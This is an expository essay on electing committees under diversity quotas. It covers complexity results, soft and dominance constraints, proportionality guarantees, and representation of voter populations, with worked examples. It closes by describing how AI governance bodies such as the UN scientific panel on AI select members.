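When each candidate belongs to at most one group, finding the winner is easy. Bredereck and colleagues consider the candidates from the highest score to the lowest and add each one if the remaining seats would still be enough to meet the quotas. With only the floor of two southerners, the count goes as follows:

1. A gets a seat, which leaves three seats for the two southerners still needed.
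2. B gets a seat, which leaves two.
3. C and D don't get seats, because either would leave one seat for two southerners.
4. E and F take the last two seats.

The result is ABEF, with 290 approvals. Bredereck and colleagues proved that this method always finds the best feasible committee, if one exists, under three conditions. The committee's score must be the sum of its members' separate scores, each quota must consist of a floor and a ceiling, and any two groups must either share no candidates or have one entirely inside the other. The last condition allows quotas for countries and continents together, because every country's candidates also belong to its continent.

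Adding the floor of two women breaks that condition, since G is both a woman and a southerner. The same procedure now accepts A, because A belongs to a feasible committee, ACEG. It then rejects B, accepts C, rejects D, and finishes with E and G. The result is ACEG, with 245 approvals, although the feasible committee CDEF has 250. Replacing one member at a time doesn't help, because every feasible committee that differs from ACEG by one person has fewer approvals. Improving on ACEG requires replacing A and G with D and F at once.

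Efficient methods can still make such linked replacements when the quotas cover two attributes. Bredereck and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find the best committee in polynomial time if a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores and the groups divide into two families that each meet the earlier condition on overlaps. Sex could be one family and region the other. The quota for southern women is allowed because they can be placed in the first family as a subgroup of women. Intersectional quotas therefore don't always make the count harder.

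When quotas cover three attributes, it can be hard even to find out whether any committee meets them all. Suppose a board has *n* seats and must have exactly one member from each of *n* regions, one from each of *n* professions and one from each of *n* age bands. Each candidate has one region, profession and age band, so the organisers need *n* candidates, no two of whom share any of these. This problem, called three-dimensional matching, is NP-hard. Bredereck and colleagues used it to prove that checking whether a suitable committee exists is NP-hard with three families of non-overlapping groups, even before any votes are considered.

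Celis and colleagues proved a similar result for candidates who may belong to three or more groups of any kind. It holds even if all the quotas are floors or all are ceilings. Relaxing the ceilings by a fixed factor doesn't generally help, because deciding whether a committee can meet the relaxed ceilings is also hard in the worst case.

The form of the quota also matters. Some quotas allow only certain numbers, with gaps between them, such as "an even number of junior members" or "either none or three". The table gives Bredereck and colleagues' results for cases where a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores.

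| Structure of the groups | Floors and ceilings | Any set of permitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One family | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Two families | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Three families | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Proportional approval voting and Chamberlin–Courant are harder, because a member's contribution depends on who else is on the committee. Finding the best committee is NP-hard for both, even without quotas. When groups don't overlap and each has a minimum and maximum number of seats, a fast method that repeatedly adds the permitted candidate who raises the score most always gets at least half the best possible score. A randomised method from Celis and colleagues gets about 63% on average. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee more than that for Chamberlin–Courant with ranked ballots, even with quotas on only two non-overlapping groups.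 Most computer scientists think P = NP is false. Without those quotas, fast methods can get as close to the best score as one likes.

### Why a real board may still manage

NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst cases as elections get larger. Choosing four people from seven gives only 35 possible committees, few enough to check by hand. Choosing nine from 30 gives about 14 million, which a computer can check one by one. Choosing 15 from 60 gives about 53 trillion, so a larger board needs a better method.

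Integer programming is the usual choice. It gives each candidate a variable that equals 1 if they are elected and 0 if not, and writes each quota as an inequality. For the seven candidates, the program is:

- Maximise 90*A* + 85*B* + 70*C* + 65*D* + 60*E* + 55*F* + 25*G*
- Seats: *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* + *E* + *F* + *G* = 4
- Women: *C* + *D* + *G* ≥ 2
- Southerners: *E* + *F* + *G* ≥ 2
- Southern women: *G* ≥ 1

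The result is ACEG with the last line and CDEF without it. General-purpose software can solve such programs, and a third or fourth attribute only adds more lines.

The problem becomes smaller still because candidates with the same attributes are interchangeable as far as the quotas are concerned. If the board needs one northern woman, C is always at least as good a choice as D. The count then only has to decide how many members to take from each combination of attributes. With floors of two women and two southerners, there are only four possibilities:

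| Northern men | Northern women | Southern men | Southern women | Best committee | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | CDEF | 250 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ACEG | 245 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | CDEG | 220 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | CEFG | 210 |

Bredereck and colleagues used this idea to prove that the difficulty comes mainly from the number of attribute labels, such as "woman" or "southerner". If a board's score is the sum of its members' scores and the quotas can be written as linear inequalities, the computing time may grow very fast with the number of labels but only polynomially with the number of candidates. A board with quotas for two sexes, five regions and three professions has ten labels and 30 combinations, whether 50 people apply or 5,000. Neither theorem gives a running time for a particular board, but integer programming routinely solves problems of this size.

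A board can also write quotas that are obviously feasible. Celis and colleagues point out that floors without ceilings can always be met if they add up to no more than *k* and each group has enough candidates. A nine-seat board could therefore set floors of four women, three people from developing countries and two engineers without further calculation. In the A–G election, floors of two and two add up to four, so a feasible committee must exist. The southern-woman floor raises the sum to five, so someone has to check whether a committee can meet all three floors. One can, but only because G counts towards all of them.

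Their other guarantee is that a committee drawn at random will probably meet the quotas if they leave some slack around each group's share of the candidates. This is less useful here because it assumes more than 100 × ln *p* seats, where *p* is the number of groups. Even with four groups, that is at least 139 seats.

### How much score do quotas cost?

In the worst case, a small change to a quota can drastically lower the best achievable score. Celis and colleagues constructed an election with 200 voters, 50 candidates and two seats in which raising one group's minimum from zero seats to one lowers the best Chamberlin–Courant score from 9,800 to 200. The other quotas overlap so tightly that the only committee still allowed is the two candidates every voter ranks last.

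Simple quotas do much less damage. Bredereck and colleagues proved that requiring a committee to be half men and half women lowers the best possible score by at most half. If the original winners include too many men, the board can keep all the women and the highest-scoring group of men that fills half the seats. It drops no more men than it keeps, and the dropped group scores no higher than the kept group, so at least half the score remains. The result holds for any score in which a new member adds no more to a large committee than to a smaller one inside it, as is true of the three main approval rules described earlier. This is a worst-case limit, and the loss would usually be far smaller.

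Celis and colleagues measured the loss from quotas in simulations with 400 voters, 120 candidates and 12 seats. They placed everyone on a square map of opinions, and voters preferred candidates closer to them. The voters were evenly divided among the map's four quarters, but a third of the candidates were in one quarter and a sixth in another. The table shows results from 1,000 elections for each rule. The Gini index measures how unequally the seats are divided among the quarters, and is zero when each quarter gets three seats.

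| Rule | Gini index without quotas | Score kept with three seats per quarter | Score kept with seats in proportion to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, for the favourite | 0.24 | 97.0% | 94.2% |
| Twelve votes each (bloc voting) | 0.28 | 91.6% | 88.4% |
| *k*-Borda | 0.24 | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Chamberlin–Courant, top 12 count equally | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| Chamberlin–Courant with Borda points | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

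The quotas thus lowered the score by at most about 12%, and by almost nothing under Chamberlin–Courant, although some of the 100% figures are rounded. A small loss isn't surprising in this set-up, because the groups don't overlap, every quarter has plenty of candidates, and voters in each quarter tend to like the candidates there. The quotas therefore mostly require what the voters want anyway. A quota for a group with few candidates and few supporters, such as G, could lower the score more.

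Even then, a lower score doesn't necessarily make the board worse. Bredereck and colleagues call the loss in score a purely technical measure and note that a diverse committee often leads to better results for society in ways the score doesn't capture.

### Softer designs

Hard quotas can fail completely. If G withdraws from the A–G election, no committee includes a southern woman, so no committee is feasible and the rule returns nothing. Aziz (2018), in *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, therefore treats floors as goals to meet as far as possible. The rule takes a single ranking of the candidates, which could come from votes or from an assessment of merit, and works in four steps:

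1. While some group is below its floor and seats remain, add the highest-ranked candidate from such a group.
2. Fill any seats left over with the highest-ranked remaining candidates.
3. Swap a member for an outsider whenever this brings some group closer to its floor without making any other group's shortfall worse or creating a new one.
4. Swap in a higher-ranked outsider whenever the member they would replace isn't needed for a floor.

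As a result, no single swap can bring the committee closer to its floors in the sense of step 3. A committee member can rank below someone left out only if the member has an attribute that the other person lacks and the committee has no members with that attribute to spare. When all three floors apply and G is a candidate, the rule elects ACEG. If G withdraws, it elects CDEF, which meets the two floors that can still be met.

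The rule is fast enough to run by hand for a small board. But because it runs in polynomial time and checking feasibility is NP-hard, it can't always find a committee that meets every floor when one exists, unless P = NP. Soft quotas also put less pressure on organisers to find a candidate from a marginalised group, because missing a soft quota doesn't stop the election as missing a hard one would. The organisers can fill the board and report a shortfall, so the group depends on somebody caring about that report.

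*Electing a committee with dominance constraints* (Ianovski, 2020) allows a different kind of requirement, that the committee have at least as many members from one group as from another. Two such requirements can balance Democrats and Republicans without fixing the number of either, so independents can still win seats. Setting both the floor and the ceiling for each party at *k*/2 would leave no seats for independents. In the A–G election, requiring at least as many southerners as northerners would have the same effect as a floor of two southerners, since everyone is either northern or southern and the committee has four members. The difference would matter on a board where some members represent no region. The requirement also still works if the size of the board changes.

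The flexibility of dominance constraints makes the winning committee harder to find. Deciding whether a good enough committee exists is NP-complete even if no candidate belongs to two groups. Ianovski found a polynomial-time method for non-overlapping groups whose comparisons form a tree. The method doesn't cover requirements that two groups each have at least as many members as a third, unless the two are also compared with each other. Integer programming also works here when the number of groups is small.

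A third approach drops group targets and maximises an overall measure of diversity. *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections* (Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik, 2026) uses several measures that ecologists use to describe the mix of species in a habitat. The simplest counts how many different labels appear on the committee. Others, such as the Simpson and Shannon indices, also reward an even spread across labels. The organisers decide how much score they will give up, and the rule selects the most diverse committee within that limit.

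Böhm and colleagues tested this on 687 elections for ten seats. Under top-*k* approval, the winning committees averaged about 70% of the best possible diversity by the Simpson index and about 80% by the others. Accepting a score up to 10% lower raised these averages by 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the index and how approvals were scored. But in some elections, even giving up half the score didn't produce the most diverse committee. Almost all the data came from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on city projects, so most of the "candidates" were projects such as parks and sports facilities.

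Each candidate has only one label in this model, so covering both sex and region requires combined labels such as "southern woman". In the A–G election, a 10% allowance means a committee needs at least 279 approvals. ABCE, with 305, has three of the four labels, and no permitted committee has more. Every committee with all four labels includes G, and the one with the most approvals, ACEG, has 21% fewer than ABCD, so even a 20% allowance would not be enough to elect her this way.

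A more troubling problem for a marginalised group is that the indices treat all labels alike. ABCE and ABCG, which has 270 approvals, are equally diverse by every index in the paper, because each has two northern men and one person from each of two other groups. Whether the missing group is southern women or southern men doesn't affect the score. CDEF counts as less diverse than either, although half its members are women and half are southerners. An index therefore suits a board that wants variety in general, but not one that has a reason to include a particular group.

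### What if the votes are biased?

The usual objection to quotas is that they override the voters. In the A–G election, voters could approve G, but few did. Putting her on the board ahead of B replaces their judgement with that of whoever wrote the quota. A defender may answer that the approvals are distorted, because voters underrate candidates from some groups or never had a fair chance to hear of them.

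*Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (2023) models committees as having a true quality and an observed score, which differ because of bias against a disadvantaged group. If the truly best committee has *k* members, *g* of them from that group, and bias shuts the group out, the elected committee can lose a share of *g*/(2*k*) or more of the best possible quality. On a board of ten where the group should have had four seats, that is at least a fifth. Guaranteeing the group a minimum number of seats can then recover quality, even if the biased ballots make it look like a loss.

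The A–G numbers show how much bias it would take. Without quotas, the winners include A and B, with 175 approvals between them, while the two ordinary floors replace them with E and F, who have 115. If E and F would have had more than 175 approvals from unbiased voters, the floors improve the committee. That requires bias to have removed over a third of their approvals. The floor for southerners alone replaces C and D, who have 135, so it improves the committee if bias removed more than about 15%. (This assumes that the other candidates' approvals are accurate. If voters also underrate women, the second figure is higher.)

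The two sides therefore disagree about a fact that can't be determined from the ballots. A southern candidate with 60 approvals looks the same whether voters were prejudiced or simply preferred others. Other evidence is needed, such as whether assessors rate the same application differently when they know where the applicant comes from. Without it, someone who defends a quota as a correction for bias is guessing how large the bias is. They could still defend the quota on other grounds, such as Mansbridge's argument about legitimacy, which doesn't depend on the voters having made a mistake.

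Simulations by Celis and colleagues show that election results can be biased even when no voter is prejudiced. Each simulated voter judges candidates only by how close their opinions are to the voter's own, so the bias comes from the voting rule and the list of candidates. Under bloc voting, the quarter of the opinion map with the most candidates won few seats because its candidates split their supporters' votes. Three of the five voting rules divided the seats less equally than a random draw, which had a Gini index of 0.22.

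This supports a narrower reply to the objection. Even when every ballot is sincere and fair, a group can lose seats because too many of its members stood, and a quota can restore those seats with little loss of score. But both versions of Chamberlin–Courant reduced the distortion without quotas, so a group with enough voters might do as well under a better voting rule as under a quota. This does not apply to a group like southern women in the A–G election, whose votes were not split because they had only one candidate, with 25 approvals.

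Bias can affect people differently when they belong to more than one disadvantaged group, and *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) argues for intersectional floors in that case. It also cautions that its model leaves out how people respond to a quota, and that favouring some groups can make others feel pushed aside. The paper recommends combining floors with information campaigns, better-structured evaluations and more transparency, because a floor can counter the effects of bias in one selection without making the next assessors less biased.

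## Does a seat for a group's member give that group the candidates it prefers?

A quota for women ensures that women sit on a board, but the women who voted may have preferred other women, or men. One remedy is to use the representation constraints introduced earlier to guarantee groups of voters a minimum number of the candidates they prefer. Another is to keep the ballots anonymous and rely on a proportional rule, but quotas exclude some committees, which may weaken the protection the rule offers.

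### Floors for voters as well as candidates

Relia's model in *DiRe Committee* (short for "diverse and representative") sorts candidates into groups, such as women, and voters into populations, such as Californians. Anyone can belong to several. The organisers first work out which *k* candidates each population *P* would elect by itself. Call this the population's own list, L(*P*). The winner is the highest-scoring committee W of *k* members that satisfies

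- |W ∩ *G*| ≥ the floor for *G*, for every group of candidates *G*
- |W ∩ L(*P*)| ≥ the floor for *P*, for every population of voters *P*

The first line is an ordinary quota and the second is a representation constraint. Relia sets no maximums, and every minimum is at least one, citing the UN General Assembly, where each member country has a representative however small its population. Finding the winning committee is NP-hard even if voters are grouped by only one attribute, though checking every possible committee is still feasible for a small board.

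In the four-candidate example from the first section, the three Californians rank the candidates *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, and the Illinois voter ranks them *c*₄, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₁. The first two candidates are men and the last two are women. With two seats, California's own list is {*c*₁, *c*₂} and Illinois's is {*c*₂, *c*₄}. There are only six possible committees:

| Committee | Borda score | One man and one woman? | From California's list | From Illinois's list |
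|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*c*₁, *c*₂} | 17 | No | *c*₁, *c*₂ | *c*₂ |
| {*c*₁, *c*₃} | 13 | Yes | *c*₁ | Nobody |
| {*c*₁, *c*₄} | 12 | Yes | *c*₁ | *c*₄ |
| {*c*₂, *c*₃} | 12 | Yes | *c*₂ | *c*₂ |
| {*c*₂, *c*₄} | 11 | Yes | *c*₂ | *c*₂, *c*₄ |
| {*c*₃, *c*₄} | 7 | No | Nobody | *c*₄ |

Relia names {*c*₂, *c*₃} as the best committee that meets every floor, but {*c*₁, *c*₄} also meets them all and has the same score of 12, so the result depends on the tie-break.

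Of the two tied committees, {*c*₁, *c*₄} gives each state its first and last choices, while {*c*₂, *c*₃} gives each state its second and third. Each voter gives either committee three Borda points, so *k*-Borda can't separate them. Chamberlin–Courant, which counts only a voter's favourite member of the committee, scores {*c*₁, *c*₄} higher, by 12 points to 8. The only woman in {*c*₂, *c*₃} is on neither state's list, so the man alone satisfies both representation constraints.

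### How often can a committee meet every floor?

Relia tested the model on simulated elections with 100 voters, 50 candidates and six seats. Each voter's ranking was a noisy copy of one shared ranking. Candidates and voters each had up to four attributes, and each attribute divided them at random into two to six groups. Adding attributes made it less likely that any committee could meet every floor. A committee could meet all the floors when there were as many floors as seats, but when there were four times as many, the best committee met about half.

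The score also fell. Under *k*-Borda, winners kept an average of 99% of the unconstrained score when candidates had one attribute and voters had none, and 43% when candidates had two attributes and voters had one. No committee was feasible with more attributes than that.

These results probably make the model look harder to use than it would be on a real board, because Relia also drew the floors at random. If an attribute divides the candidates into two groups of at least six, each floor can be anything from one to six. In 21 of the 36 possible combinations, the two floors add up to more than the committee's six seats, so no committee can meet both. When the floors for each candidate attribute added up to less than six, a feasible committee existed in all but one of the simulated elections.

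The unmet representation constraints were disproportionately those of smaller populations, even under rules designed for proportional representation. But the simulation doesn't show what would happen to a small, marginalised community with distinctive views. Relia assigned voters to populations at random, so any differences between populations arose by chance. Small populations may have done worse simply because combining a few noisy rankings produces a more unusual list than combining many.

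Two tests used real data. In one, 26 countries ranked ten Eurovision songs, and the rule selected five. Requiring a song from each region kept 97% of the score, requiring one in each language kept 88%, and requiring both kept 82%. The other test, described in the previous section, selected 12 of 81 UN resolutions from the votes of 193 countries. One quota required two resolutions on each topic, and the other required six classed as significant votes. Either quota alone kept 99% of the score, but no selection could meet both. Across the two tests, the feasible cases averaged 93%, the figure Relia gives in the shorter published version. All these requirements concern attributes of the songs and resolutions, so the tests give little evidence of how much the score would fall if the selection had to represent groups of voters.

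### Who pays for the quota?

A committee can meet every floor and still serve one population better than another. Relia's second paper, on allocating utility fairly, gives an example in which ten voters in California and nine in Illinois fill four seats from eight candidates. The Californians rank the candidates *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄, *c*₆, *c*₅, *c*₈, *c*₇, and the Illinois voters rank them *c*₅, *c*₆, *c*₇, *c*₈, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, *c*₄. Candidates *c*₁ to *c*₄ are white and the others are African-American. The men are *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₅ and *c*₆. The committee must have two members of each sex, two of each race and two from each state's own list.

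A population's utility here is the number of Borda points that one of its voters gives to the four members together.

| Committee | Score | California's utility | Illinois's utility | Meets the floors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₅, *c*₆} | 342 | 18 | 18 | No, all men |
| {*c*₁, *c*₃, *c*₆, *c*₈} | 286 | 16 | 14 | Yes |
| {*c*₁, *c*₃, *c*₅, *c*₈} | 285 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| {*c*₁, *c*₃, *c*₅, *c*₇} | 284 | 14 | 16 | Yes |

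Without floors, the two states do equally well. Under the best committee that meets the floors, each Californian loses two points and each Illinois voter loses four. That committee includes California's favourite, *c*₁, but not Illinois's, *c*₅. Replacing *c*₆ with *c*₅ lowers the total by one point and gives both states a utility of 15.

Relia then imagines that the ten Californians are men and the nine Illinois voters are women. This is awkward for anyone who defends the quota on behalf of female voters, because seating two women then hurts each female voter twice as much as each male voter. A small change to the committee removes this difference, so a board could check for it before announcing a winner.

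Relia proposes three tests for such a check, based on whether one population would envy another:

- **Favourites:** every population's first choice is on the committee.
- **Equal utility:** every population gets the same number of points from the whole committee.
- **Weighted utility:** every population gets the same fraction of the points it could get from its guaranteed seats, counting only members from its own list.

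Each test has a looser version that accepts a second or third choice, or a small difference in utility. A committee can pass some tests and fail others. The 285-point committee passes the first two but not the third, because California gets 12 of a possible 13 points from its own list and Illinois gets 11. The 284-point committee passes the third test because it gives both states 12 out of 13, but now Illinois has the higher total utility.

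No committee can pass the favourites test if the populations have more separate favourites than there are seats. A committee can pass the equal-utility test by making everyone worse off. For instance, {*c*₂, *c*₄, *c*₆, *c*₇} meets the floors and gives each state 13 points, so a board still needs the overall score to choose between committees that treat the states equally.

Requiring exact equality also lowers the score. For each year from 2000 to 2020, Relia selected 12 UN resolutions and treated the continents as voter populations. On average, selections under the favourites test had 88% of the score of the best selection that met the floors, compared with 48% under equal utility and 94% under weighted utility. Weighted utility lowered the score least, but it doesn't count how a population feels about members from other lists, so a group could pass that test while strongly opposing most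 of the board.

### When a quota rules out a group's candidates

Guarantees such as justified representation don't require populations to be defined in advance. However, they assume that any *k* candidates can form a committee, and quotas rule out some of those committees.

Suppose a board has ten seats, five for women and five for men. Half the voters approve one set of five men, and the other half approve a different five men. Each half would deserve five seats without the quota, but the quota allows only five men to serve, so no committee can give both halves five candidates they approve.

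Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023), in *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, define a weaker guarantee that some feasible committee can always meet. Suppose a group *S*, out of *n* voters, asks for ℓ members whom they all approve. For every feasible set *T* of candidates that the other voters might want instead, the request must pass at least one of two tests:

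- ℓ of the group's commonly approved candidates can serve together with *T* on a feasible committee.
- |*S*|/*n* > ℓ/(|*T*| + ℓ), which means the group is asking for fewer seats per voter than *T* would give everyone else.

If the request passes for every *T*, the group deserves ℓ seats, and at least one of its voters must approve ℓ members of the committee. In the ten-seat example, each half deserves two seats. A request for two seats conflicts only with sets of four or more men, and 2/(4 + 2) is less than one half, so it passes. A request for three conflicts with a set of three men, and 3/(3 + 3) is exactly one half, so it fails.

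How much a small group loses under a quota depends on whom it supports. Suppose the earlier blocs of 64, 24 and 12 voters elect a board of nine that must include at least four women. If the bloc of 12 supports one man, five other men are enough to keep him out, so his supporters need more than a sixth of the vote, or 16.7 votes, to guarantee him a seat. The threshold was ten votes before the quota, so the bloc loses its guarantee. If its candidate is a woman, she can be kept out only if other candidates fill all nine seats, so the threshold stays at ten votes.

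If all three blocs approve only men, proportional approval voting gives them four, one and no seats, just as it would on a board of five. The other four seats go to women nobody approved. But if the smallest bloc is the only one to approve a woman, she wins a seat, and would win it with only one supporter. A quota therefore helps voters who support the kind of candidate it favours, whether or not they belong to the favoured group.

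A larger group can recover some of its guarantee by approving candidates in more than one category. In an example from Masařík and colleagues, a committee has ten seats for one category and 20 for another. A group with 41% of the voters agrees on 11 candidates in the larger category. It would deserve all 11 without the quotas, which reduce that number to eight. If its members also agree on four candidates in the smaller category, it deserves ten.

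### Overlapping quotas cause more trouble

Even when a suitable committee exists, a familiar voting rule may not choose it. Masařík and colleagues proved that proportional approval voting and Phragmén's rule keep their guarantees in every election only if the feasible sets of candidates form a matroid. A set is feasible if it can be completed into a committee that meets the quotas. In a matroid, whenever one feasible set is smaller than another, some member of the larger set can join the smaller one without making it infeasible. Quotas on groups that don't overlap meet this condition, but quotas on both sex and region may not.

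The A–G election from the previous section shows the difficulty. Suppose the committee must include at least two women and two southerners. A, C and E can serve together because G can complete the committee, and C, D, E and F also meet both quotas. But neither D nor F can join A, C and E, because adding D leaves only one southerner and adding F leaves only one woman.

Now suppose that 76 voters approve A, C and E, and the other 24 approve D and F.

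| Committee | Members approved by each of the 76 | Members approved by each of the 24 | Proportional approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDE, which breaks the floor for southerners | 3 | 1 | 163.3 |
| CDEF | 2 | 2 | 150 |
| ACEG | 3 | 0 | 139.3 |

Without quotas, the larger group deserves three seats and the smaller one deserves one, and ACDE gives them those seats. With quotas, the choice is between CDEF and ACEG. The larger group has 76% of the voters, just over the three quarters it needs to claim three seats, so the weaker guarantee requires ACEG. The other 24% fall just short of the quarter they now need to claim one seat. Proportional approval voting elects CDEF, which breaks the guarantee.

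The minority benefits from this failure, since it gets two members instead of none. A board that wanted to protect small groups might reasonably prefer CDEF, even though only ACEG meets the formal standard. Proportionality under quotas sometimes protects a majority from overrepresented minorities, and whether that is desirable depends on why the board has quotas.

One way to weaken the guarantee is the "restrained" version in *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023), which lets a group object to a committee only if the group could do better no matter which current members the other voters kept, up to their share of the seats. Masařík and colleagues point out a serious weakness. Suppose a board must have 50 men and 50 women, and two halves of the electorate approve different sets of 50 men. All the men's seats can then go to the men one half approves. The other half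 has no valid objection, because the first half can keep its 50 men as its share of the board, which leaves no men's seats to fill.

In other elections the restrained version is stronger. Suppose a committee has 20 seats, with at most 14 for each of two categories. Half the voters approve ten candidates in the first category, and the other half approve three different candidates in the first and ten in the second. The base version guarantees the first half of the voters seven seats, while the restrained version guarantees them ten. Masařík and colleagues find the restrained version more convincing here. They combine the two versions into a stronger guarantee that can always be met when the constraints form a matroid, but it is not known whether it can always be met under all other constraints.

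Quotas also weaken the guarantee that some committee is in the core, meaning that no coalition of voters could use its share of the seats to do better. Becker, Greger and Peters proved in 2026 that such a committee always exists in approval elections without quotas. For elections with quotas, *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* proves only that some committee is always in an approximate, restrained version of the core. Sometimes no committee satisfies the exact restrained version, even when the quotas form a matroid.

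### Ranking first and applying quotas afterwards

Kwacz, Papasotiropoulos and Skowron (2026) show in *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* that a seemingly simpler method can go badly wrong. The method is to produce a fair ranking of the candidates and then go down the list, skipping anyone who would break a quota. In a small version of their example, three regions have one seat each. Region 1 has candidates *x*₁ and *y*₁, region 2 has *x*₂ and *y*₂, and region 3 has *x*₃ and *y*₃. Of 100 voters, 51 rank the candidates *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, and the other 49 rank them *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃.

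A proportional ranking alternates between the camps: *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, *x*₃, *y*₃. The organisers go down the list. They seat *x*₁, skip *y*₁ because region 1 is full, seat *x*₂, skip *y*₂ and seat *x*₃. The 49 voters get none of their candidates, although the ranking was fair. Aziz's soft-quota rule from the previous section would elect the same three people from this ranking.

Kwacz and colleagues instead adapt the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which applies the quotas while it distributes the seats. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in any order. (With tied rankings, "at least as high as" replaces "above".) The strength of its claim to the next seat is its number of voters divided by one more than the number of seats it already has. The rule finds the coalition with the strongest claim that still has an eligible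 candidate, narrows its set of candidates to one by repeating the comparison inside that set, and seats that person. In the three-region example:

1. The 51 voters have the strongest claim, and *x*₁ gets a seat.
2. Their claim falls to 51/2 = 25.5, so the 49 voters are next. Region 1 is full, which rules out *y*₁, so *y*₂ gets a seat.
3. The claims are now 25.5 and 24.5, and *x*₃ gets the last seat.

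The larger camp gets two seats and the smaller gets one. Kwacz and colleagues proved that the rule always meets their proportionality standard for ranked ballots when the constraints form a matroid. For any other constraints, it fails in at least one possible election. This is a limitation for boards with overlapping quotas, such as the World Athletics Council, whose elections have both gender and geographical requirements.

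In tests on actual ballots from 1,070 Scottish local elections, the rule kept an average of 97% of the *k*-Borda score, and a variant of it did about as well as the best existing rules on measures of fairness to groups. But none of these elections had quotas, so the tests don't show how the rule would perform with the quotas Kwacz and colleagues adapted it for.

The rule also works poorly with approval ballots. If a group deserves ℓ seats on a board of nine, the rule can elect a board on which every voter in the group approves of at most ℓ/2 members. Kwacz and colleagues recommend established rules such as proportional approval voting when approval ballots are enough and there are no complicated constraints.

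### Does a population have a preference?

Relia's approach can protect groups too small for any of these proportional guarantees. It can do so only if the organisers know the populations in advance and each population has a meaningful collective preference, and either condition can fail.

Organisers have to link ballots to personal information to know which population each voter belongs to. Masařík and colleagues object that this information is sensitive, and that someone must decide beforehand which of it matters for fairness. If the organisers record voters' region but not their disability status, for example, the model can't protect disabled voters as a population. Proportional rules avoid this problem.

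A group's collective preference can also leave out a minority within the group, which is the first section's problem with majorities on a smaller scale. Suppose seven of a population's 12 voters approve one set of nine candidates and the other five approve another. For a board of nine, top-*k* approval fills the population's list with the seven voters' candidates. Seating a member from that list satisfies the representation constraint but leaves the other five voters unrepresented.

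Choosing the list by proportional approval voting is fairer, since the list would contain five of the larger faction's candidates and four of the smaller faction's. But any of the nine can still meet a floor of one. The main election then picks whichever of them adds most to the whole committee's score, so voters outside the population strongly influence who represents it. The same thing happened in the four-candidate example, where *c*₂ could represent Illinois as its second choice and was also popular in California.

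Defining smaller populations doesn't necessarily solve this, because fairness to two populations doesn't ensure fairness to the people who belong to both. In the UN data, Relia found selections of resolutions on economic development that were fair to every continent and every economic group of countries, but not to economically underdeveloped countries in Africa. The reverse occurred in 14.8% of cases in the simulations, where a committee was fair between the intersections but unfair between the broad populations. Relia attributes both findings to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses in the subgroups.

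Before adding a representation constraint, organisers could check whether a group's members agree with each other more than with outsiders. If they do and the group is large, a proportional rule may already protect it. If they agree but are few, a representation constraint can secure them a seat that a proportional rule can't guarantee. If they don't agree, their "collective preference" mostly reflects the method used to calculate it, and a guaranteed seat may satisfy only one faction.

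The closest equivalent for an appointed AI governance board would be to ask organisations from each affected community for a shortlist and appoint at least one person from each list. Under the model, a long shortlist would leave much of the choice to the appointing body, which could pick the person it finds most agreeable. A shortlist of one or two names would give the community's organisations more control over who gets the seat, though those organisations might not represent the whole community.

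## How do AI governance bodies choose their members now?

This section describes five AI governance bodies: the UN's scientific panel on AI, two advisory bodies under the EU's AI Act, the trust that elects most of the AI company Anthropic's board, and the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. None of them fills all its seats by an election under quotas, and none reserves a seat in its published rules for someone from a community's own shortlist. Two have held small elections under a quota, but only among their own members to choose co-chairs.

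The model of a constrained election still describes much of how an institution appoints a panel, with the institution's assessment of the applicants in place of ballots. The official accounts of the UN and EU selections give the criteria but no scores, so an outsider can check whether a panel meets its numerical quotas but can't tell whether a higher-scoring panel would also have met them, or how much the quotas lowered the score.

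### The UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The only numerical limit on the panel's makeup is that no more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation. The Secretary-General also had to consider expertise, a mix of disciplines, geographical and gender balance, different levels of technological development and nominations from member states, but the Assembly set no numbers for these.

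The open call for the panel ran for five weeks in autumn 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel has 19 women and 21 men.

A limit of two members per nationality guarantees at least 20 nationalities on a panel of 40, but not which ones. Twenty rich countries with two members each would have met this limit. The actual panel has 37 nationalities, based on the country listed for each person on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, and only China, Germany and the US have two members. Princeton and ETH Zurich have also reached the limit for affiliations.

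The UN has 193 member states and the panel has 40 seats, so the Assembly could not have guaranteed every country a seat, and 156 states have no national on the panel. The Assembly could have guaranteed a minimum number of seats to each of the UN's five regional groups, but it asked only for balance. How balanced the panel looks depends on the measure used. The table compares the panel with one that gives each group seats in proportion to its number of states.

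| UN regional group | Members on the panel | Seats in proportion to number of states |
|---|---|---|
| African | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern European | 3 | 5 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 4 | 7 |
| Western European and others | 15 | 6 |

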